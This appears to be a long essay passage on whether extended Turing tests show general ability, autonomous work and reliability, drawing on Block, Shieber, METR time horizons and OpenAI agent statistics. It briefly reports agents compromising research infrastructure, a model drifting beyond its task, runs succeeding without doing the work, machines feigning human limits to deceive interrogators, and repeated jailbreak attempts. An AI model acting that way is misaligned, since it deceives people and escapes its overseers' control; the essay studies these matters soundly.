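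Erika Johnson's account for the university describes their main example, the physicist Stephen Hawking. For much of his life he communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They conclude from this that the ability to move should not be a condition of intelligence. Hawking would have failed a strict Total Turing Test, which is a good reason not to treat that test as a measure of intelligence.

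Hawking's example shows that somebody can remain brilliant after losing almost all movement, but not that a mind can do without a body altogether. He could walk and use his hands until his illness began in his early twenties, and afterwards he could still see, hear and feel. Kapor could accept the example without changing his argument, since an interrogator who questioned Hawking by text would have been talking to a man with a human childhood.

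Chen and his colleagues would do better to rely on what the models can do. If a machine solves unfamiliar problems as well as people do, the lack of a body has not prevented it from learning how. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) makes the related point that there is little basis for saying grounding matters if researchers cannot measure any difference between models with it and models without it.

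Researchers have since measured some differences between people and models in ratings of bodily action and in free associations, but those studies do not show how much the differences affect anything else. Misjudging "Flugly" might only make a model a poor choice for naming toys, but underestimating how much a job depends on the legs could lead it to give bad advice to somebody with an injured knee. An interrogator who cared more about competence than imitation would test the model's advice on practical problems like the injured knee.

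## Can a machine pass without general ability, or fail despite having it?

An interrogator who asks for advice about an injured knee can judge a machine's competence from the answer. Her verdict in a Turing test is only about whether the machine seems human, but Kurzweil treats a pass as proof of competence too. He claims that if the interrogator is competent, only a machine with human-level intelligence can pass. The claim needs three premises:

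1. An interrogator can put any intellectual problem into words.
2. A competent interrogator will pose enough different problems to cover the range of human ability.
3. No shortcut survives the questioning. A shortcut is any way of producing human-seeming answers without the abilities a person would need.

The first premise is close to true. An interrogator can type a question about almost any subject, and Turing stated a chess problem in a few short sentences. Some problems take a person weeks to solve, too long for an interview, but the interrogator can still bring them up.

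The second premise depends on the interrogator and the rules. Questions about knowledge or reasoning were rare in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), compare the test to an experiment designed to detect nothing, a design that psychology students learn early to avoid. If the interrogator finds no difference between the candidates, either the machine is intelligent or she asked the wrong questions, and the result does not show which is true.

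Rules can also exclude the questions that would expose an impostor. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could pass for one of the researchers when given ten years of that researcher's messages. Friends and colleagues picked the model over the real researcher in 7 of 20 rounds, and over a friend posing as the researcher in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance. But the players had at most ten minutes and a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The topic was partly meant to prevent questions like what one friend had given another for a birthday. The model might have done much worse if such questions had been allowed.

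### A machine that looks up every reply

The best-known challenge to the third premise is an imaginary machine from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). To build it, a huge team of programmers would list every conversation two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side always replied sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

When the interrogator types her first sentence, Block's machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and sends its second sentence. After her next message, the machine keeps only the conversations that match all three sentences, chooses one again and sends its fourth. It continues like this for an hour without working anything out. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

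Block was arguing against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anybody says. His machine has that capacity but no intelligence, so whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. His argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. He considered the objection that it would have to store far too much. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10^1500 possible conversations. He replied that physical limits do not affect an argument about the concept of intelligence.

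That reply is fair, but it makes the argument less effective against Kurzweil. His claim is about machines that somebody might build and enter for a test, so a machine that nobody could build is not a counterexample.

### Why a short test rules out the table

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how little conversation is needed to rule out Block's machine. In computer science, an interactive proof is a way for one party to convince another of a claim by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose a man claims that two networks of points and lines have different structures, and you cannot check this yourself. You secretly choose one, redraw it with the points moved around, and ask him which one it was. If the structures were the same, he could only guess, and his chance of being right ten times in a row would be 1 in 1,024.

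Shieber argues that a Turing test provides similar evidence, because the interrogator's questions are a sample of those she could have asked. If a machine can respond sensibly to only half of all possible lines of questioning, then by his formula the chance that it responds sensibly to more than three quarters of k randomly chosen ones is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 lines of questioning and 1 in 140 million for 300.

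Each sample in this calculation is a separate conversation, and the machine has only nine interviews in a three-trial session of the Kapor–Kurzweil bet. A machine that can handle half of all conversations would handle at least seven of nine about 9 per cent of the time. Interrogators also do not choose their questions at random, though a good one may do better than chance by following up weak answers. Shieber's comparison with interactive proof is more persuasive as an analogy, which is how he offers it, than as a source of exact odds.

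His argument about the size of the table is much stronger. To handle most possible questions, the table needs a reply to each of them, and their number grows exponentially with length. English is so predictable that each extra character adds only about one bit of information, but that still doubles the number of likely messages. With 400 characters of questions, the interrogator can therefore choose among about 2^400, or 10^120, likely inputs.

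Shieber cites an estimate from physics that the universe can store no more than about 10^120 bits. The table would reach this limit after 400 characters of conversation, or about 80 words, which take two minutes to type at 40 words a minute. A table that covered only half the inputs could handle just one more character.

Even a large error in the estimate of the universe's storage capacity would not make the table feasible for a long test. If the universe could store 10^1200 bits, the interrogator could rule out the table by typing about 4,000 characters, which takes about 20 minutes. Ruling out Block's machine therefore doesn't require questioning a candidate for hours.

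A pass is evidence of general ability only if the interrogator was free to ask anything. Outsiders have to trust that she was, because a staged product demonstration looks just as impressive on paper. Shieber points out that a transcript of a pass is poor evidence for anyone who was not involved, because the interrogator may have kept to subjects she knew the machine could handle.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the table would be as mindless as Block thought, though no organiser of a Turing test will ever have to settle the question. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its use of language shows this, not its inner workings. By contrast, *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) argues that if scientists had a working computer model of a mind, an automatic process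 could in principle convert it into a table of its replies, and that this table might be as intelligent as the model.

Shieber says he has answered only Block's argument. A different machine that lacks general ability might still pass without storing every conversation.

### Deflection behind a modest persona

Block suggested a more practical machine that would combine a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. It could be simpler because it would only have to do as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored, ramble and complain about the test. McDermott objects that many people have taken such suggestions to mean that programmers will always have some trick available, although nobody has specified a set of tricks that would work.

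A language model is now a more realistic example of a machine that might pass without general ability. Developers can train or prompt it to seem like a person of modest abilities, such as a tired shop worker who left school at 16 and hates puzzles. It can then answer the questions it can handle and deflect the rest. Unlike Block's machine, it composes replies to questions that nobody foresaw, so its developers cannot take all the credit for them. But its abilities may still be much narrower than its conversation suggests.

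Presentation matters a lot in short tests. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* found that the same models passed robustly only with a persona prompt, which changed how they behaved but not what they had learned. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite an online game in which over 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with a person or a persona-prompted model. When players were chatting with a model, they correctly identified it in only 60 per cent of games.

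The rules allow candidates to deflect questions. When Turing's imagined machine declines to write a sonnet, it claims it never could write poetry, and many human foils could honestly say the same. A single "I don't know" is therefore almost worthless as evidence, so the interrogator has to ask many hard questions and compare how often each candidate can answer.

The table below gives invented figures for a three-party test. The machine can answer 30 per cent of the hard questions, and the foils can answer 50 per cent on average. The interrogator decides that the candidate who answers more of them is the human, and guesses if they tie. In the last column, foils differ in how much they know, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

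| Hard questions to each candidate | Accuracy if all foils know equally much | Accuracy if foils vary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 72% |
| 20 | 91% | 83% |
| 60 | 99% | 88% |
| No limit | 100% | 91% |

Two hours of hard questions would nearly always expose the machine if all foils were alike. When foils vary, some know less than the machine, and asking more questions doesn't change that. The interrogator may also draw the wrong conclusion from the number of correct answers, as one of Jones and Bergen's interrogators did by taking ignorance as a sign of a human.

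Choosing stronger foils would help more than adding hours. If the foil could answer 80 per cent of the questions, five questions would identify the machine 95 per cent of the time. Samotsvety's definition requires roughly this kind of foil, while the bet leaves the choice to its committee. But to pass against a stronger foil, the machine would need to know more than an ordinary person.

An expert can make deflection harder by asking about what the candidate has chosen to say. Turing compared his game to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the candidate has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator points out that a winter's day would scan, but the candidate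 says nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator then mentions that Christmas is a winter's day, and the candidate answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

A machine can avoid this examination by refusing to write the sonnet, but it has to talk about something for two hours. If the shop worker says he likes fishing, the interrogator can ask how he would fish differently if the river rose overnight, and then question his reasons. She can also teach both candidates an unfamiliar game. Since she supplies all the knowledge they need, neither can blame a poor performance on missing knowledge, though either can still claim to be bad at games.

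Long expert questioning therefore makes deflection riskier but does not rule it out. The third premise holds best when the foils are strong and willing to attempt hard questions, because a machine that keeps declining them will then stand out. If the machine answers as many hard questions as ordinary foils do, and answers them as well, there is little reason to call its success a shortcut. It has shown an ordinary person's range on the subjects that came up, which may fall far short of an expert's.

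### How a capable machine can fail

Turing considered the objection that a machine might think, but so differently from a person that it would fail the test. He pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Turing called the objection "a very strong one", but thought it need not trouble anyone if a machine did pass. His reply defends inferring intelligence from a pass, but not inferring a lack of intelligence from a failure.

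The simplest way for a capable machine to fail is to tell the truth when the interrogator asks whether it is human. A developer who wanted a trustworthy assistant might consider that answer a success.

A machine can also give itself away by being too fast or knowing too much. A person given a 2,000-word contract would need several minutes to find a clause that contradicts another, and most people would miss it. A machine that found it in three seconds would fail the test because it did the task better than a human would. The developers can add a delay and tell the machine to overlook the clause, but the interrogator then sees less ability than the machine has.

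A machine can also fail because of its style, which may have nothing to do with its ability. Block thought a good interrogator might detect a "machinish" manner in a genuinely intelligent machine. According to Hayes and Ford, some judges in the Loebner contest took a human for a machine because she wrote clear, well-organised paragraphs.

Hayes and Ford conclude that a machine built to pass must always think about the impression it is making, and they call such a machine "an artificial con artist". One Loebner Prize winner sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then corrected it at human speed. Hayes and Ford compare such work to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. French made a similar objection to testing every flying thing against a seagull.

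The comparison is a little unfair to the machine. To hide its knowledge convincingly, it has to judge what a shop worker would know, which requires some understanding of people. But a machine could be excellent at chemistry, law and planning without being good at this, and its failure would then show only that it judges poorly what other people know.

An organiser might try to avoid false failures by asking interrogators whether each candidate seems at least as intelligent as an average person. Block rejected this change because it would define intelligence by people's judgements of intelligence, and because interrogators might still mark a machine down for an unfamiliar style of thought. The first objection matters less if the test is only meant to provide evidence, but the second still applies.

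### What length does to each kind of result

Imitation also has to be almost perfect. Hayes and Ford point out that a man who failed to seem feminine in 10 per cent of what he said would nearly always lose Turing's original game. A longer game gives a machine more chances to make such a slip, either by lacking a human ability or by showing one that humans don't have.

Suppose that 1 in 100 replies from a capable machine reveals that it is a machine, for example by being too knowledgeable, and that 1 in 10 does so for a machine without general ability. Suppose also that the interrogator notices every such reply and needs only one to identify the machine. At the pace of Jones and Bergen's games, the machine sends about four replies in five minutes and 88 in two hours. The table shows how often each result would occur.

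| | Generally capable machine | Machine without general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Correct pass: 96% in five minutes, 41% in two hours | False pass: 66% in five minutes, 0.01% in two hours |
| Fails | False failure: 4% in five minutes, 59% in two hours | Correct failure: 34% in five minutes, 99.99% in two hours |

A long expert test reduces false passes far more than correct ones, but it also makes false failures much more common. Judging by the 15-minute games, real interrogators miss many giveaways, so the actual changes would be smaller. Developers can make false failures rarer by improving the imitation. If only one reply in 1,000 gave away the capable machine, it would pass 92 per cent of two-hour interviews. Better imitation would help the weaker machine less, because its mistakes come from a lack of ability.

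## Would a pass show that a machine can work on its own?

A machine that passes a two-hour interview has handled everything the interrogator asked, but she prompted it throughout. An interview can test much of the reasoning that autonomous work requires, but few of the other abilities.

### What the interrogator does for the machine

Suppose a charity wants to know why its donations fell last spring. In an interview, an expert might ask which records the candidate would check, then how it would allow for donors who give every other year, then what it would tell the trustees. Each question gives the candidate its next step. If the candidate forgets that Easter fell earlier than the year before, the expert can ask about it. She also decides when to change the subject, so the candidate never has to judge whether the job is finished.

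An employee with the same assignment gets one message and a deadline. They have to find the records, discover that half of them are in another system, and work out whom to ask for access. Somebody may have entered the March figures twice without anyone noticing, so no one will point out the error.

A machine in a two-hour interview would receive a new message about every 80 seconds if the interview moved at the pace of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games. Those messages can keep the machine on task even if the interrogator isn't trying to help.

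The table below uses invented figures to show how much difference it makes when somebody notices mistakes. Each step has a 2 per cent chance of a mistake that ruins the result unless an expert spots it and the machine corrects it.

| Steps in the task | Success if nobody notices mistakes | Success if an expert notices four in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% |
| 200 | 2% | 45% |

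A machine that noticed four in five of its own mistakes would do as well alone as this one does with the expert. An interrogator who points out every mistake immediately cannot tell the two machines apart. She would learn more by keeping quiet about a mistake and waiting to see whether the candidate notices it.

### Abilities that an interview leaves out

Candidates have to choose their own subgoals only if the interrogator leaves a problem vague. People still choose most of the subgoals even at OpenAI, where researchers work every day with AI agents, which are language models running in software that lets them use tools and take one action after another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its coding agents wrote. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

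A text interview can show that a candidate knows how to search a database, but not that the candidate would search the right one or notice if the search silently left out half the records. In an interview, a plausible wrong answer counts as a good one unless the interrogator knows better. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* describes the same problem in real work, reporting that assignments OpenAI's agents had apparently finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

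A candidate that can only type messages also has little opportunity to exceed its authority. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. An interrogator could ask a candidate whether it would do such a thing, but the candidate could say no and still do it. Ability doesn't guarantee restraint either. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review by the blogger thezvi, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems, but poor at working out what the user wanted and prone to drift beyond the task. This is one reviewer's impression, though he says most of the feedback on the model has been negative.

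Two hours is also too short to show whether a machine learns a job. An employee who misfiles invoices in the first week should be filing them correctly by the fourth.

### The case for the interview

Supporters of the long test can reply that an expert need not stick to questions and answers. A software engineer could ask for a program that schedules hospital shifts, find a fault in it, add a rule about night work and keep revising it with the candidate for two hours. The candidate would have to remember earlier decisions and see what each change affected. A mathematician could do the same with a proof. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* proposes experts as both interrogators and foils for a similar reason, and gives a software programmer as an example of a foil.

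Conversations like this are part of real research. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea behind the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

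However, a long session is not necessarily a long task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation organisation METR, makes this distinction. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. By the same reasoning, a two-hour interview on 20 unrelated subjects is a six-minute task done 20 times. The shift-scheduling program is a better test because each revision depends on the ones before it.

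The need to seem human also makes the test a worse measure of how well a machine works on its own. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the machine would have to wait a plausible time before handing over its program. A verdict of "human" does not record whether the program worked, so an organiser who wanted to know would have to save the program and run it.

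### How METR measures longer tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR measures length by the time a skilled person needs, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works for 12 hours.

To measure it, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It generally gives them the same instructions as the agents and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs that earned a success without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

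P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the system should complete 75 per cent of four-hour tasks and 25 per cent of 36-hour ones.

These are averages over tasks of very different kinds. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original task set. Among tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

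*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It attributed the rise in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, which matter most when nobody is helping. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that. METR (2026) had already noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

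The exact values are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the horizon for Opus 4.6 anywhere from about five to 28 hours.

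The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its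 staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

An interrogator could use that last task, since it requires no tools and fits easily into a chat. An interview could therefore reveal some of the weaknesses that matter for autonomous work. But the interrogator would need to know which scores were good, and an average human foil might do no better than the machine.

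### An old model that passes

LLaMa-3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, did about as well as GPT-5 in the 15-minute Turing test, though GPT-5 could probably do much more work on its own.

METR's log does not include a horizon for LLaMa, so this comparison uses the general trend, projected back from o3, which came out nine months after LLaMa. A leading model of July 2024 would have had a horizon of about 45 minutes if horizons doubled every seven months, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated for the period since 2019, or about 23 minutes if they doubled every four months. GPT-5's horizon was three to six times as long as these estimates, and Opus 4.6's was at least 16 times as long.

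The short test could not detect such a difference, because even a perfect imitator wins only half its games. Once a model reaches that level, more ability need not raise its score.

Whether the same would happen at two hours depends on how the interrogator uses the time. LLaMa might get through two hours of chat about food, work and holidays if it didn't contradict itself. Two hours of revising one program would be much harder, because it would have to avoid or repair mistakes that affect all its later work. Passing that kind of interview would be better evidence of autonomy, although the interrogator would still be guiding the machine with questions.

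Stretching the interview to two days would change the test a great deal if the interrogator set an assignment in the evening, went home, and examined the result in the morning. The machine would then have to plan its own work overnight, and she would be assessing something she had not watched it produce. The extra time would change little if she kept typing throughout.

### How agents do without help

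OpenAI's records of its own research show that agents still often need help. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A success rate that includes tasks where people stepped in overstates what the agents could have done alone.

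OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 counts unaided work separately. It estimates that agents working on their own completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. As Infobae notes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the rise may not be due to better models.

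How often agents succeed alone depends heavily on the kind of work. They did so in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. According to TechRadar, they managed 69 per cent of communication tasks between August and October, 58 per cent of analysis and 43 per cent of building research infrastructure. An interview is almost entirely communication, with some analysis, and these are the kinds of work at which the agents did best.

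The October figures imply that OpenAI's agents succeeded half the time on tasks of roughly two hours, compared with METR's figure of 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview. Part of the gap may come from how METR times its tasks. Its professionals start with no knowledge of the project, and someone who already knew it might finish much sooner. The technology writer Ramez Naam mentions estimates that this could make up to a tenfold difference, enough to account for most of the gap.

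It would not account for the larger gap that Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* when he requires 80 per cent success. He estimates that agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times too long. Those benchmark estimates are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, so the multiples are less exact than they look. But companies' real tasks are messier than METR's, which have clear instructions and results that software can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

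Open-ended research is even messier. According to Infobae, some OpenAI researchers said that agents still lacked "research taste" and produced low-quality work ("AI slop") that needed close review before anyone scaled it up. TechRadar also lists experiment planning among the agents' weaknesses. But one researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead of AI much longer in coming up with ideas.

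A machine that can't work on its own can still be extremely useful with supervision. In an OpenAI survey described by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the company's newest internal model to working with both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The same researchers' agents were failing about two thirds of the longer tasks when left alone. An expert who interviewed such a model for two productive hours could easily overestimate what it would do without supervision.

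### Adding work to the test

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* proposes letting candidates act as well as talk, for example by using the internet, placing online orders, putting together a presentation, or building a website, though its own experiment included none of these tasks. The paper argues that if people could not tell an AI from a human across long, varied and complex interactions of this kind, that would be robust evidence of human-level intelligence, at least in the virtual world.

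Even a simple errand would add to the evidence from an interview. An interrogator could give each candidate £60 and an hour to order the ingredients for a dinner for six, including a guest who cannot eat walnuts. The candidate would have to find a shop that delivers, replace whatever is out of stock and stay within the budget. The interrogator could then check the order itself and mark the candidate down if the main course was missing, however good the explanation.

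A trial as a remote colleague would go further. Suppose a software company takes on a person and a machine for a week and tells the team that one of the two is a machine. Both get the same assignments and work through chat, email and the company's code. The team could correct a mistake on Monday and see whether it recurs on Thursday. It could also give both newcomers access to a payroll folder they don't need, then check whether either opened it.

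The human newcomer would be a fair comparison, because METR bases its two-hour tasks on what a new employee or a freelancer with little background could do in two hours. The company should also record how often somebody had to step in, as OpenAI did, since a patient colleague can help a weak newcomer get through a week without anybody else noticing.

A working week has room for ten four-hour assignments. If the machine completed 35 per cent of them alone, as OpenAI's agents did with the longer tasks in October, and a human newcomer completed 70 per cent (an invented figure), the machine would match or beat the person only about 8 per cent of the time. The team would therefore usually see a gap of that size within one week, whatever it thought of the newcomers' conversation.

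It would also become harder to interpret what it means if the team identifies the machine. In October, the typical OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices. If human newcomers are allowed to use agents this way, much of their code will be machine-made, and the team may be unable to recognise the person from the work. If they aren't, the machine will be compared with someone working without agents, which few programmers in the industry still do. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* suggests that both candidates might collaborate with other AIs, which makes the problem worse.

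If the trial would give the same result with the machine openly labelled, it is no longer a conversation test. The trial measures whether the code runs, how often colleagues step in and who opens the payroll folder, and none of these depends on anyone mistaking the machine for a person. Disguise could spoil the measurements, since a machine that finished an assignment in ten minutes would have to hold it back for hours to pass as a person. Colleagues might judge work more harshly if they knew a machine had done it, but the company can prevent this without a disguise, by removing the names before anyone reviews the work.

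## Does passing an interview predict reliability across millions of uses?

A long Turing test can miss rare faults, just as a company's week-long trial of a machine can. In the trial, one copy does ten or so assignments. If the company then releases the machine to the public, the same model may hold a million conversations a day, and a fault too rare to show up in the trial could affect thousands of people.

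### What nine interviews can establish

In a three-trial session of the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, the machine gives nine interviews. If it gets through all nine without a fault, its failure rate could still be as high as 28 per cent per interview, at 95 per cent confidence. A machine that failed that often would have about a 5 per cent chance of nine faultless interviews (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

For n faultless interviews, the highest compatible failure rate is

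1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. The table applies this to a system that holds a million sessions a day.

| Faultless interviews | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | 280,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Three thousand two-hour interviews would take one interrogator about three years of full-time work, not counting the human foils' time. If one interview went wrong, the organiser would need about 4,700 in total to support the same claim that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent.

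These are upper limits, so the machine may fail much less often. But nine interviews are too few to reliably distinguish a good machine from a mediocre one. A machine that fails once in 1,000 interviews would pass all nine 99 per cent of the time, and one that fails once in 100 would do so 91 per cent of the time. At a million sessions a day, the second machine would produce 9,000 more failures.

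Under the bet's rules, a machine can also pass all three trials even if one interrogator in each identifies it, which makes three failures in nine interviews. That record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 66 per cent.

Interrogators fail a candidate only for seeming like a machine. If a candidate recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller, the interrogator may still call it human, since people make such mistakes too. A machine judged human nine times could therefore have given many false or harmful answers.

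### Why the public is harder to satisfy

The calculation assumes that the interviews are a random sample of the conversations the machine will have later, but interrogators are a poor sample of the public. They know they are taking part in a test and probably write in complete sentences. Other users might paste in half a spreadsheet with no explanation, write in a language the organisers never tried, or ask about chest pain.

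Some situations are so rare that no practical number of interviews is likely to include them. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves a certain medical emergency, and that the machine always gives the wrong advice about it. Nine randomly chosen conversations would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of including this emergency, and 3,000 would have only a 26 per cent chance. If the public had a million conversations with the machine each day, it would give the wrong advice to about 100 people a day.

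Unlike interrogators, attackers can start again. Someone who wants a model to help with a crime can try one wording after another in new conversations, and can automate this with software. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of working, about 700 attempts give an even chance of success and 3,000 give a 95 per cent chance. Once somebody finds a wording that works, others can use it on every copy of the model.

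Copies of a model also share honest mistakes. Suppose a new drug has a name much like an older drug's, and each pharmacist has a 1 per cent chance of confusing the two. Among 1,000 pharmacists, about ten will get it wrong. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of the same confusion, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of its 1,000 copies will make the mistake and a 1 per cent chance that all of them will. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the worst case is far worse. Interviews held before the drug came out could not have revealed the problem.

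### Half the time or four times in five

Tests of practical work provide much larger samples than interviews, and they show how quickly performance falls as the required success rate rises. METR's best-known figure, the 50 per cent horizon, is the task length at which a system fails half the time, which is too often for most purposes. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, almost 11 times shorter, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For earlier models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 80 per cent horizon was four to six times shorter.

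In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to predict this drop. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by how long the task would take a person. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of finishing two days' work. This would happen if a task had many steps and failing at any one of them ruined the whole task.

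Under this hypothesis, the horizon at a success rate p is

T(p) = T(50%) × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

A model's 80 per cent horizon should be 0.322 times its 50 per cent horizon, and its 99 per cent horizon should be about a seventieth of its 50 per cent horizon. This prediction was roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Ord had data for, which had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. For Opus 4.5, the predicted 80 per cent horizon is 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure.

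In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had allowed the failure rate to change during a task, using the formula

Chance of success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and λ sets the overall scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a given 50 per cent horizon, a lower k means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones, so very reliable performance is limited to even shorter tasks than Ord had thought.

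The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for a model with Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon.

| | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| METR's estimate | 27 minutes | None |

A falling rate accounts for much, but not all, of the gap. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k, closer to the human value, which would have explained the rest. He was puzzled that the fitted value was about the same as for other agents, and thought noise in the data might be the cause.

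The data are noisy. The upper limit on Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon was over 20 hours. METR (2026) later reduced that limit from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times by adding tasks, though it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours.

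Much useful work requires at least 99 per cent reliability, but nobody has a good estimate of the 99 per cent horizon for any of these models. METR explains that measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in 50 had a faulty answer key, even a perfect agent would score only 98 per cent. Ord notes that two curves fit the existing data about equally well but give 99 per cent horizons that differ by a factor of 20. He calls the true values "deeply uncertain".

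METR expects time horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at 50 and 80 per cent. Naam argues that progress on real work has been slower. In his analysis of OpenAI's research tasks, the 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. His analysis covers only four months at one company, but METR's tasks do leave out several things that make real work less forgiving, including other agents and, in most cases, penalties for mistakes, according to a METR statement that Witkin cites in *Against the METR graph*.

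### Succeeding every time

An agent with an 80 per cent success rate might succeed 80 per cent of the time on every task, or it might always succeed on four-fifths of tasks and always fail on the rest. In the first case, retrying a failed task usually works. In the second, retrying never helps, but users can learn which tasks to avoid.

Researchers can distinguish these cases by repeating each task, as Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) did for simulated customer service in *τ-bench*. A language model plays a customer, and an agent with access to a company's database has to handle the request while following the company's policies. The scorer checks whether the database ends up in the right state, so an agent that issues the wrong refund fails even if the conversation was friendly.

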